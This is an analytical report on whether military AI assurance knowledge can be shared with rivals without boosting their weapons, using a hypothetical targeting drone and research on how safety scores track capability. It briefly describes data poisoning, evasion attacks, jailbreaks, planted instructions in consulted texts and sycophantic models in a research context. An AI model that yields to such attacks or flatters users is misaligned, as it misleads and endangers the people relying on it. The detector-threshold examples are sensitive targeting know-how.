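# Whether military AI assurance knowledge can be separated from capability knowledge

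## What is military AI assurance, and what would it mean to share it?

Military AI assurance means finding out whether an AI-enabled weapon or decision aid does what it should, and making it more dependable. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". Armies have long tested their own weapons, but it is less clear whether a state should share assurance with a rival, which would mean helping that rival test its AI.

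A state has reason to want its rival's armed AI not to misfire. If a rival's drone hits a patrol boat during a stand-off, the state that owns the boat may be unable to tell whether the strike was deliberate, and may fire back. But that state does not want the drone to fight better, because it may have to fight against it. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes this dilemma for Washington, since help that makes Chinese AI safer might also advance its capabilities. Its model for the right kind of help is the permissive action link, a Cold War lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working without an authorising code.

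*Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that complex and opaque military technologies will produce accidents and sabotage, and that superiority over other forces is not the same as security. Some of these weapons are already in the field. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly choose and strike targets with no operator (Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent reported a new timetable for it in December 2026 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

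Capability is what a system or force can do when it works, such as finding, tracking or hitting targets. The sender is the state that shares assurance knowledge, and the recipient is the rival that receives it.

### One drone, from requirement to fielding

Suppose an army orders a small drone that searches an area for tanks, marks what it finds, and attacks once an operator approves the target. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, is a similar real drone. Just Security describes it as able to recognise and track targets itself, while an operator reportedly makes the final decision.

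The army first sets a requirement, and it matters which measures the requirement uses. Suppose testers show a prototype 100 tanks and 900 trucks, and it flags 95 of the tanks and 45 of the trucks. Its recall, the share of real tanks that it finds, is 95%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 95 out of 140, or 68%. A contractor paid only for recall has no incentive to reduce the false alarms. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the maker of a chemical-agent detector is rewarded only for catching attacks, and false alarms may rise until troops cannot use the detector.

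Engineers then gather pictures of vehicles, label them and divide them into sets. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs how the department tests AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, calls for four. Developers train the network on the training set and adjust its settings with the validation set. Developers and testers share a test set. Only the testers hold the independent test set, which has no pictures in common with the others and includes conditions the developers did not train for.

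Verification checks whether something matches its developers' description and specifications, and validation checks whether it represents the real world well enough for the intended use. (The term "validation set" uses the word in a different sense, which often causes confusion.) If every picture of a tank has the right label, the drone's data may pass verification, but they fail validation if the engineers took every picture in July and the army expects to fight in January.

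Test and evaluation is the military process of trying a system against stated requirements and judging the results. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, separates developmental testing, which checks technical specifications, from operational testing, which concerns tactics and operating concepts. For the drone, developmental testers might measure how many tanks it finds from 300 metres up. Operational testers would give it to soldiers in a mock battle, with other soldiers hiding the tanks. The US Department of Defense manual also requires trials of counter-AI, measures to deceive, degrade or defeat an opponent's AI. These include evasion (fooling the network with a disguised target) and data poisoning (corrupting the pictures the network learns from).

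One property these trials measure is robustness, which is how well performance holds up when inputs change, whether naturally or because an enemy changed them. Engineers use the word in two senses, according to the U.S. Department of Defense guidebook. It can mean that small changes in the input don't change the output, or that the worst output is still tolerable. The drone could be robust in the first sense but not the second. For example, dust on the lens might never change its answers, while one unusual paint scheme makes it mistake an ambulance for a tank.

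Calibration is how closely the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the drone marks a thousand objects as tanks with 90% confidence, about 900 should be tanks. If only 600 are, an operator who relies on the figure may approve strikes on some of the other 400. Operators can also err by consistently rating a machine's dependability too high or too low, which Pentagon testers call automation bias.

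The testers use the results to define an operating envelope, the conditions in which they have shown the drone to work, such as in daylight, below 400 metres and with no snow on the ground. They then write an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the drone is acceptably safe and dependable for its stated use. The top claim might be that the drone finds tanks inside its envelope and does not endanger civilians or friendly troops beyond an agreed limit. Smaller claims support it, such as that the network tells tanks from buses and that the operator can always call off an attack, and each is backed by test results.

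The next steps are approval and fielding. In the United States, a Pentagon directive requires an additional review for weapons that can pick their own targets. In mid-2026, the White House told the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days. A Senate committee has proposed writing the review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's text would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that such weapons work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". In the same year, the Pentagon requested two-thirds less funding for that office. Assurance work continues after fielding because engineers retrain the network, sensors age and the battlefield changes. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make any declaration of assurance depend on continued monitoring and retesting.

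### Why learned systems are harder to assure

A programmer writes the rules of a conventional fire-control program, and an inspector can read them. The drone's network contains no written rule for recognising a tank. Its behaviour comes from patterns in the training pictures and is stored in what may be hundreds of millions of numbers, few of which mean anything to a reader. Training twice on the same pictures can produce two different networks. When the drone mistakes a bus for a tank, there is usually no faulty line of code to find. The cause may be something the training pictures had in common, such as a muddy background.

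Testers cannot make up for this by trying every possible input. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Aircraft testers also face endless possible conditions, but they can test a few speeds and assume smooth behaviour in between, and they know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges that for most learned systems, no theory predicts where sudden changes in behaviour will occur. They can occur anywhere inside the envelope, as well as at its edges. Standard test designs that interpolate between tested points therefore tend to overestimate how predictable the system is.

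Testers can still use statistics to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose the drone classifies 3,000 civilian trucks and mistakes none for a tank. If its true error rate is p, the chance of making no errors is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the drone mistakes fewer than about one truck in a thousand for a tank. But this holds only if the test trucks are a random sample of those the drone will encounter.

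An enemy will try to make battlefield conditions differ from those in the test sample. Once its soldiers have seen the drone at work, they will hang nets over their tanks, paint patterns on them and set out decoys, and they may look for one disguise that always works. A flaw that appears once in a thousand random encounters matters little until an opponent finds it and makes it appear every time. A good average score can hide such a flaw, so the Pentagon's guidebook recommends measuring worst-case performance separately and searching for failures deliberately.

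### Five kinds of assurance knowledge

This work produces a lot of material that one state could share with another. RAND distinguishes technical from nontechnical cooperation and considers the nontechnical kind less risky. That distinction is too coarse for weapons, because a test plan that contains no algorithms might still be very useful to an enemy. The table sorts the material by what it contains.

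| Kind of knowledge | What it contains | Example from the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Technical methods | Ways of building or checking systems in general | A training recipe that adds fog and dust to pictures so that the network learns to recognise vehicles through them |
| Findings about particular systems | What a given system got wrong, and when | A report that the drone takes snow-covered buses for armoured carriers |
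| Test content | The pictures, scenarios and simulators that testers use | The independent test set of labelled vehicle pictures |
| System-specific plans and arguments | How one system is to prove itself, and for what use | The drone's test plan and assurance case, with its heights, weather limits and rules for operators |
| Organisational process | How people divide, review and record safety work | A rule that someone outside the development team must approve every software update |

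These categories are distinct but can appear together. The evaluation harness, the software that feeds pictures to the network and scores its answers, is a method, while the pictures are test content. A failure finding may be evidence in an assurance case, but a sender could share one without the other.

Sharing can also be public. The Pentagon has cleared its guidebook and its testing manual for public release, so any rival can already read them. In CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on 22 practices, including that test plans should identify possible catastrophic errors and how to prevent, detect and remedy them. Most of that is organisational process, and some is general method.

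### What would count as separable

Sharing an item is separable if the recipient's accident risk falls while its combat performance, its knowledge of the sender and its immunity to the sender's countermeasures stay about the same. Write R for accident risk per mission, P for combat performance, K for knowledge of the sender and I for immunity to countermeasures, and let Δ stand for the change that the item brings about. The definition then asks for:

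- ΔR < 0
- ΔP ≈ 0
- ΔK ≈ 0
- ΔI ≈ 0

The comparison is with the same recipient over the same period without the item, because the recipient would have worked some things out for itself. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of what American researchers do, but argues that a technical lead of even a few months could be important. The sender has to judge what counts as "about the same", and a more nervous sender will set a tighter limit.

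Accident risk, R, also needs a narrower definition here than it often has. It covers only unintended harm, such as strikes on civilians, friendly troops or forces that the recipient had no order to attack. Kapusta and colleagues also count damage to "mission outcomes" as a harm, so under their definition a mishap can include the drone overlooking a tank as well as striking a bus. That definition suits an army looking after its own weapons, but a sender who used it would have to count every improvement in the rival's aim as a gain in safety.

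An item can pass one of these tests and fail another. The fog recipe reveals almost nothing about the sender's own weapons, but a network that recognises buses through fog will probably recognise tanks through it too, so P rises. The report about snow-covered buses may leave P unchanged and still expose a weakness in the sender's drone, which raises K. If the sender instead warns the recipient of a fault in the recipient's own drone that the sender had meant to exploit with decoys, the recipient can repair it and I rises. The rule about outside approval seems harmless on all three counts, but it may also do nothing for R if the recipient's officers sign the form without checking.

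R measures the risk of each mission but not the number of missions, which may change once the recipient has the knowledge. "Seatbelts and brakes", as RAND puts it, could help the recipient drive faster and more dangerously. Suppose shared knowledge halves the chance of an accident on each flight, and the recipient, now more confident in its drones, flies three times as many missions. Accidents then rise by half, even though the item was separable by every measure above.

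## Is making a weapon more reliable the same as making it more effective?

Assurance knowledge can be shared separately from capability knowledge only if it makes the recipient's weapons safer without making them more effective. A formula that American engineers developed in the 1960s suggests this may be impossible, because reliability is a factor in combat effectiveness.

### The effectiveness formula

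In September 1963 the US Air Force set up the Weapon System Effectiveness Industry Advisory Committee (WSEIAC), a group of industry and government specialists, to find a way of predicting how well a weapon would do its job. New weapons cost so much that the Air Force could test only a few of them, and many, such as missiles, work only once. It therefore had to rely on indirect evidence that they would work. WSEIAC's *Final Summary Report* (1965) defines effectiveness as the extent to which a system can meet the requirements of its mission, and makes it depend on:

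- availability (A), the weapon's condition when the order comes, at a moment nobody can predict
- dependability (D), its condition during the mission, given its condition at the start
- capability (C), the results of the mission, given the weapon's condition during it

In the simplest case the weapon either works or doesn't. Each factor is then a probability, and effectiveness is their product:

E = A × D × C

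Suppose an army's drones are ready to fly 90% of the time. A drone that takes off keeps working to the end of its mission 70% of the time, and one that keeps working destroys its target 80% of the time. Effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, or about 50 successes for every 100 orders. If engineers raise dependability, the second figure, from 0.7 to 0.9, effectiveness becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. That is a gain of 29% with the same sensor and warhead, so 100 of the more dependable drones are as dangerous to the enemy as about 129 of the old ones. A perfect sensor and warhead without the gain in dependability would have raised effectiveness less, to 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63.

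Because the factors multiply, modest weaknesses can together make a very poor weapon. WSEIAC found an Air Force requirement that set separate minimum figures for different parts of a system's performance. A system could have met every minimum and still worked fewer than 4 times in 100. A system that depends on ten steps in a row would work that rarely if each step succeeded 72% of the time.

Later American reviews found the same problem in the field. *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design*, a report to Congress by its auditors at GAO, warned that many aircraft, ships and tanks might be capable of their missions, but that this was "often of little value" because the forces could not adequately operate, maintain or support them all. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2005), reported that new weapons were doing better at their missions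 in trials but getting harder to keep available. It suspected that the Pentagon was treating reliability and maintenance as "a second tier capability" in its hurry to field weapons, a description that still counts reliability as a kind of capability.

Reliability may also affect all three factors. The *Maintainability, Availability & Operational Readiness Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* counts it as a direct component of both availability and dependability. Engineers have to design for reliability from the start, which shapes the design and therefore what the weapon can do.

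The case is even stronger for weapons that rely on machine learning. A motor failure in flight lowers a drone's dependability (D), but when its network mistakes a bus for a tank, every part may be working perfectly, so the mistake lowers its capability (C). A method that reduces such mistakes therefore raises capability in WSEIAC's sense. An engineer could improve a missile's wiring without changing its guidance, but much of the assurance work on a drone's network concerns how well it recognises things, and the drone finds its targets by recognising them.

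### AI safety methods with a second use

RAND makes a similar argument about AI in general, and describes several ways in which safety research can end up improving performance.

Some methods are directly dual use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce higher-rated ones. RAND points out that the raters can reward Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality, so the method can serve either side's values. That is different from making a model more capable, but the same training also makes models better at doing what users ask, which an army would want from a planning assistant.

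Some safety researchers have tried to track such side effects, known as capability externalities. *Representation Engineering (2023)*, a paper on AI transparency, includes a checklist for explaining how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The capabilities it lists include "executing clear instructions", classification, and state estimation, which means working out where something is and what it is doing. These tasks make up most of what a targeting drone does. A researcher who made a language model more honest might pass this checklist, but one who made a tank detector more accurate would have trouble passing it, even if the work protected many civilians.

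Developers can also repurpose safety tools. RAND gives the example of an evaluation that measures how well a model can help with offensive cyber operations. A developer who wants a model to have those skills can use the same evaluation to train it.

Other safety work yields insights that improve performance later. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network works internally, mainly to provide evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In a few cases, according to RAND, its discoveries have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems. The resulting systems were more efficient but no safer, and they suit developers with fewer resources, such as Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced chips because of export controls. Most interpretability findings may never help anyone build a better weapon, but a sender can't tell in advance which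 ones will.

China may discover most of this anyway, but that objection is weaker if progress at the leading AI companies becomes much faster, because a lead of a few months would then matter more, as RAND notes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* similarly argues that a smaller gap between the two countries makes it easier for China to use AI to hold the United States at risk.

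Another weakness of the objection is that early rediscovery would reduce both the harm and the benefit of sharing, so it doesn't show that the benefit is larger. Suppose Chinese engineers would find a certain method in six months anyway. If the United States shares it now, China gets better weapons six months earlier, but the United States gains only six months of protection from accidents with the old ones.

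RAND therefore recommends nontechnical topics, such as risk management and "red lines", the points at which a system's abilities or behaviour should cause greater concern. The United States might even learn from China about incident reporting. In January 2025, when RAND was writing, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how a reporting scheme might work.

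Government talks have so far stayed close to this advice. In September 2026, according to the White House, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, and expects them to leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Brookings' *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* goes further, proposing that government experts from both countries regularly share research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. RAND's worry about repurposed evaluations would apply to some of that research.

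RAND's examples show that safety research can improve performance, but not that it always does. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* argues that the danger of cooperation depends on the area of research. It considers how far cooperation in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Sorting assurance work on weapons in a similar way has to start with how each piece of work affects the weapon's behaviour.

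### Improving, measuring and restraining a detector

The effectiveness formula measures only the chance of success, E, so it counts a drone that blows up a bus as the same failure as one that finds nothing and flies home. This gap matters when asking whether making a weapon more reliable is the same as making it more effective.

The original drone succeeds in about 50 of 100 missions. Suppose that 5 of the 50 failures are strikes on civilian vehicles, and that engineers add a final check of the camera picture that cancels 4 of those 5 strikes without cancelling any correct ones. Effectiveness is still 0.504, but wrongful strikes fall from 5 to 1. In principle, then, a weapon can become safer without becoming more effective.

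In practice, a check that stops wrong attacks will usually stop some right ones too. Assurance work can improve a weapon's performance, measure it, or reduce it in exchange for fewer wrong attacks. These effects are easiest to see in the part of the drone that decides which vehicles to report.

Suppose the drone's detector looks at 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military targets and 950 are civilian. It gives each vehicle a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. At the original threshold, it detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 10% of the civilian vehicles. That makes 45 hits and 95 false alarms. There are more false alarms than hits because most of the vehicles are civilian.

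| Detector | Hits (of 50 targets) | False alarms (of 950 civilian vehicles) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 (90%) | 95 (10%) | 32% |
| Original with a stricter threshold | 35 (70%) | 19 (2%) | 65% |
| Better detector | 45 (90%) | 19 (2%) | 70% |
| Better detector with a looser threshold | 49 (98%) | 95 (10%) | 34% |

Testing a detector doesn't by itself change these numbers. An army that has never tested its detector still gets 95 false alarms, but doesn't know it. After a test, its officers know that about two alarms in three are wrong. They may ground the drone, tell operators to be more suspicious, tighten the threshold, or send the detector back to its engineers with a list of the vehicles it got wrong. The test affects combat performance only through these choices, some of which reduce it.

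Tightening the threshold trades performance for restraint. The army gives up 10 hits to avoid 76 false alarms. It needs no new technology to do this, only a change to one number, which it can reverse at any time.

The better detector is the only one in the table that is plainly an improved weapon, because it gets as many hits as the original with a fifth of the false alarms. A standard measure from signal detection theory shows the difference. Assume that the scores of civilian vehicles and the scores of targets form two bell curves of the same width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is then

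d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For the original detector, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6. With the stricter threshold it is still about 2.6, because the network tells trucks from tanks no better than before and only reports fewer of them. For the better detector it is about 3.3.

The recipient of the better detector chooses its threshold, and the sender has no way to enforce a strict one. The sender may want to protect civilians by cutting false alarms from 95 to 19, but the recipient can instead loosen the threshold until false alarms are back at 10%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detector will then find 98% of the targets. With 49 hits and 95 false alarms, the weapon is deadlier than the one the recipient started with and no safer.

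A stricter threshold can also let the army attack more real targets when missiles are scarce. Suppose the army has only 54 missiles and fires one at each alarm, in no particular order, until it runs out. With the original threshold, 32% of the alarms are right, so about 17 missiles go to real targets. The stricter threshold produces exactly 54 alarms, and 35 of them are right, so the army attacks about twice as many real targets. If it had 140 missiles, it would attack more real targets with the original threshold (45) than with the stricter one (35).

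An army short of missiles can double its results by moving its detector's threshold, but only if it knows how many hits and false alarms each setting produces. Teaching a rival to measure those rates may therefore make its force more effective, even though the detector stays the same. The gain will be small if the rival can already run such tests, and comparing alarms with labelled pictures is not difficult. The gain could be larger for rare or disguised vehicles, because good tests for those are much harder to design.

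### Features that hold a weapon back

Some safety features do not help a drone find or hit a tank. A geographic limit prevents the drone from attacking outside an area the army has marked on a map. An abort function lets the operator call off an attack after approving it. Self-deactivation disarms the drone's warhead, for example when a set time runs out or the drone detects a fault.

Features that make a damaged weapon disarm itself usually reduce performance somewhat. Suppose 100 drones reach their search area, and 20 of them have damaged cameras. A drone with a damaged camera hits a target 40% of the time and a civilian vehicle 10% of the time. If all 20 disarm themselves, the army loses 8 hits and avoids 2 wrongful strikes. An army might reasonably reject that trade-off, but a rival would risk little by sharing the feature with it.

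The technology behind a safety feature can be more useful than the feature itself. To respect a geographic limit, a drone has to know where it is. If the enemy is jamming satellite navigation, the drone needs another way to find its position, which would also help it reach its targets. An abort function needs a radio link that works under jamming, which a commander could also use to direct attacks. A sender could share the rule for when a drone must disarm and the logic that applies it, but withhold its navigation and radio methods. The feature would then work less well in the conditions where accidents are most likely.

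A broader reply is that even a pure restraint can add combat power if it persuades commanders to use a weapon they would otherwise hold back. The formula gives the chance of success once someone orders a mission, but a general who fears that drones will attack friendly troops may never order one. Suppose an abort function sometimes triggers by mistake, lowering the drone's effectiveness from 0.50 to 0.49, but reassures the general enough to order 100 missions. The army could then expect 49 successes instead of none.

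WSEIAC left psychological effects out of its formula because it saw no good way to quantify them. Its example was a hidden squadron of wooden missiles, which might deter an enemy who thought they were real but would be useless in a war. A commander's trust in a weapon is similar, since it can change what an army does without changing the weapon.

RAND reports that American officials worried that if permissive action links, the code locks for nuclear weapons, gave Pakistan more control over launches, it would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness and the overall risk would rise. A lock doesn't increase a missile's range or a warhead's yield, but a weapon at higher readiness is more likely to be usable when the order comes, which in WSEIAC's terms is higher availability.

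This reply holds only for armies that keep the weapon out of use because they fear accidents. An army that already flies every drone it has, or that is short of batteries and trained crews, gains no extra missions from an abort function. A better detector would make that same army more dangerous at once, even if its commanders didn't change their plans. RAND's own history shows how much can depend on the recipient, since the United States shared technology for these locks with the Soviet Union, its main rival, but hesitated to share it with Pakistan.

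## Do robustness, calibration and safety scores rise with general capability?

Reasoning about detectors and code locks can show how reliability might add to a weapon's performance, but not how often it does. Machine-learning researchers have some evidence on that from testing dozens of AI models to see whether those with more general capability, meaning broad performance across tasks, also score better for robustness, calibration and safety. More capable models do much better on some tests, no better on others and worse on a few.

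A sender would want to know which kinds of reliability improve with general capability. A rival that keeps improving its models will get those kinds anyway, so the sender gains little by offering them. Help would do more good with the other kinds, because without it the rival's AI may grow more powerful while staying just as prone to accidents.

### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of safety scores with general capability in *Safetywashing*. They wanted to know which safety tests make it easy to present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which is what the title means.

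They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The scores form a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

They then reduced each row to a single number. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The weights form a vector, PC₁, and the capability score of model i is

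capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in models' results across the 12 tests, because models that did well on one test mostly did well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a very small version of Qwen-1.5 scored −7.56.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are n models with no ties, and dᵢ is the gap between model i's two ranks, the correlation is

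ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and opposite rankings −100%. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety test that correlates that strongly with capability is largely another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation under 40% as low.

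| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Stated probabilities are close to what happens | 98.5% (images), 95.5% (language) |
| Natural adversarial images | The network recognises unaltered photographs that other networks got wrong | 97.9% |
| TruthfulQA | The model doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Stated confidence matches how often the model is right | 15.2% (images), 20.1% (language) |
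| Gradient attacks on images | The network withstands tiny changes designed to fool it | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |

The capability measure for image classifiers was accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rather than the combined capability score. The calibration figures for both images and language are also correlations with accuracy.

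The two image robustness tests used 63 classifiers trained to resist attack. Both tests count as measures of adversarial robustness, but accuracy almost completely determined a classifier's rank on the natural images, while more accurate classifiers tended to rank lower under gradient attack. The natural images are a fixed set of hard photographs, a bit like pictures of a tank half hidden behind a wall, and recognising those is part of being good at recognising tanks. A gradient attack uses the network's own internal calculations to find the pixel changes that will most increase its error. In this test no pixel could change by more than about 3% of the brightness range, so a person would barely notice.

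Language models show the same split. Capability had a correlation of 81.5% with scores on questions that people wrote to fool older models, but correlations of −28.4% to −42.8% with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

TruthfulQA and sycophancy tests both concern honesty, but knowing more facts can raise a model's TruthfulQA score without stopping it from telling users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety scores rise with capability. A sender that classified methods by name, treating everything called "robustness" alike, would make the same mistake.

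Around half of the tests tracked capability closely, but the strongest models studied, such as Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, date from early 2024 and are far behind current models. Training methods have also changed, and Ren and colleagues advise rechecking the correlations whenever that happens.

### Why two calibration scores disagree

The Brier score and RMS calibration error are both common measures of calibration, but one follows accuracy almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability that a model states and what happens, counting 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c be the model's stated confidence, and a the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. The score then splits into two parts:

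Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first part is the calibration term, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which doesn't involve the stated confidence. It shrinks towards zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose three networks each mark a thousand objects as tanks, and each gives the same confidence for all of its marks.

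| Network | Stated confidence | Share right | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Original, recalibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| More accurate | 80% | 95% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |

The more accurate network still has by far the better Brier score, even though its confidence differs from its accuracy by 15 points and the recalibrated network's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. When researchers compare many models, differences in refinement are much larger than differences in calibration, so the Brier score mostly ranks the models by accuracy. It works better for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because the refinement term then changes little.

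The recalibration in the second row takes very little technology. In temperature scaling, engineers divide the network's raw scores by a constant, T, before converting them into probabilities. They choose T using labelled pictures kept out of training. If the raw score for "tank" exceeds the score for "not a tank" by 2.2, the network's confidence before scaling is 90%. A T of 5.4 shrinks the gap to about 0.4 and lowers the confidence to 60%. "Tank" still has the higher score, so the network's answer doesn't change.

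Temperature scaling also leaves robustness unchanged, as *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows for image classifiers. It shrinks the gap between the scores, but it also shrinks the effect of any change to the picture by the same factor. In practice, it only partly corrects calibration. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2026) reports that it cut the calibration error of six open language models by 10% to 15%, though the study is small and lists one model under two different sizes.

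Calibration is therefore the best candidate so far for knowledge that improves reliability without changing a detector's performance. A recalibrated drone finds the same tanks and makes the same mistakes, but its operator has a better idea of how often it is wrong. The army may still gain some combat performance, since officers with accurate confidence percentages can set a better threshold for firing when missiles are scarce.

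### Reliability in newer models

Newer studies cover AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. A military AI assistant that gathers reports and drafts a plan would work in much the same way.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. They used the 165 research tasks in the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

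The metrics were designed so that a model couldn't score well just by being accurate. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts, or fails in all five, scores 1, while one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. Robustness is an agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its normal accuracy.

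Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Larger models generally had better calibration, robustness and safety. They were often less consistent, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

Calibration improved noticeably in the latest models. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for it deliberately, so it could have risen alongside capability without being a by-product of it. That would be consistent with the low correlations in the older study. On GAIA, the agents got better at estimating their overall success rate but not at telling which tasks they would fail. An operator using such an agent could know, for example, that one in ten of its answers is wrong without knowing which ones to check.

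The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. It also relied on a language model to judge safety violations and did not test the agents against deliberate attacks.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to make mistakes would also be reliable, but current models are far from that. They also argue that measuring reliability will speed up AI development, because engineers need to know where agents fail before they can build more capable ones. That argument gives a sender reason to worry, because it implies that a testing method could help a rival advance even if the method's scores have little to do with capability.

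*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on much easier questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants.

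Part of that drop is arithmetic. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The researchers also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes models look less reliable than a random sample of easy questions would. But the differences between models are too large to dismiss. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each solve at least 98.5% of the groups when one success was enough, so a test of what a model can do at its best would hardly have distinguished them. The share they solved consistently ranged from 19% to 92%.

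Scores on tests of safe behaviour are even harder to connect with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, found that across 18 models, resistance to planted instructions tended to rise with capability, while scores on a test of harmful behaviour tended to fall. This pattern is tentative because it changed when one developer's models were excluded.

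The word "safety" may cover too many different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models' results on eight safety tests and found that the tests measured three separate abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models in much the same order, while safety tests with the same label did not. A rival's safety score could therefore rise or fall with capability depending on which test was used.

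### Does robustness grow with size?

Model size is a rough proxy for capability, and it is convenient to study because developers publish families of models that differ mainly in their number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network). Papers from 2026 differ on whether larger models in a family are more robust.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) prove in *Bigger Is Safer* that robustness rises with capacity in networks with a single linear layer, which are much simpler than real language models. The model sees a few worked examples of a task and has to handle a new case, while an adversary shifts the range of tasks away from what the model expects. The largest shift it can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of its capacity, so a model with four times the capacity can withstand at least twice the shift. Experiments on 21 real models, with up to 7 billion parameters,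 gave only qualitative support.

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, in *Decoding-Level Taboo*. Whenever a model was about to begin a new word, they blocked its first choice, forcing it to phrase its reasoning differently. Larger models generally coped better. Training to follow instructions also helped. One Qwen model kept 48% of its correct answers to mathematics problems with such training and 8% without it. However, the results varied between model families and tasks.

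Two other papers studied the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and reached opposite results. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added distracting material to the models' questions. Larger models lost less accuracy, although the benefit levelled off and the two largest did almost equally well. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) put stray instructions in texts the models were only meant to consult, and found that larger models could be less robust.

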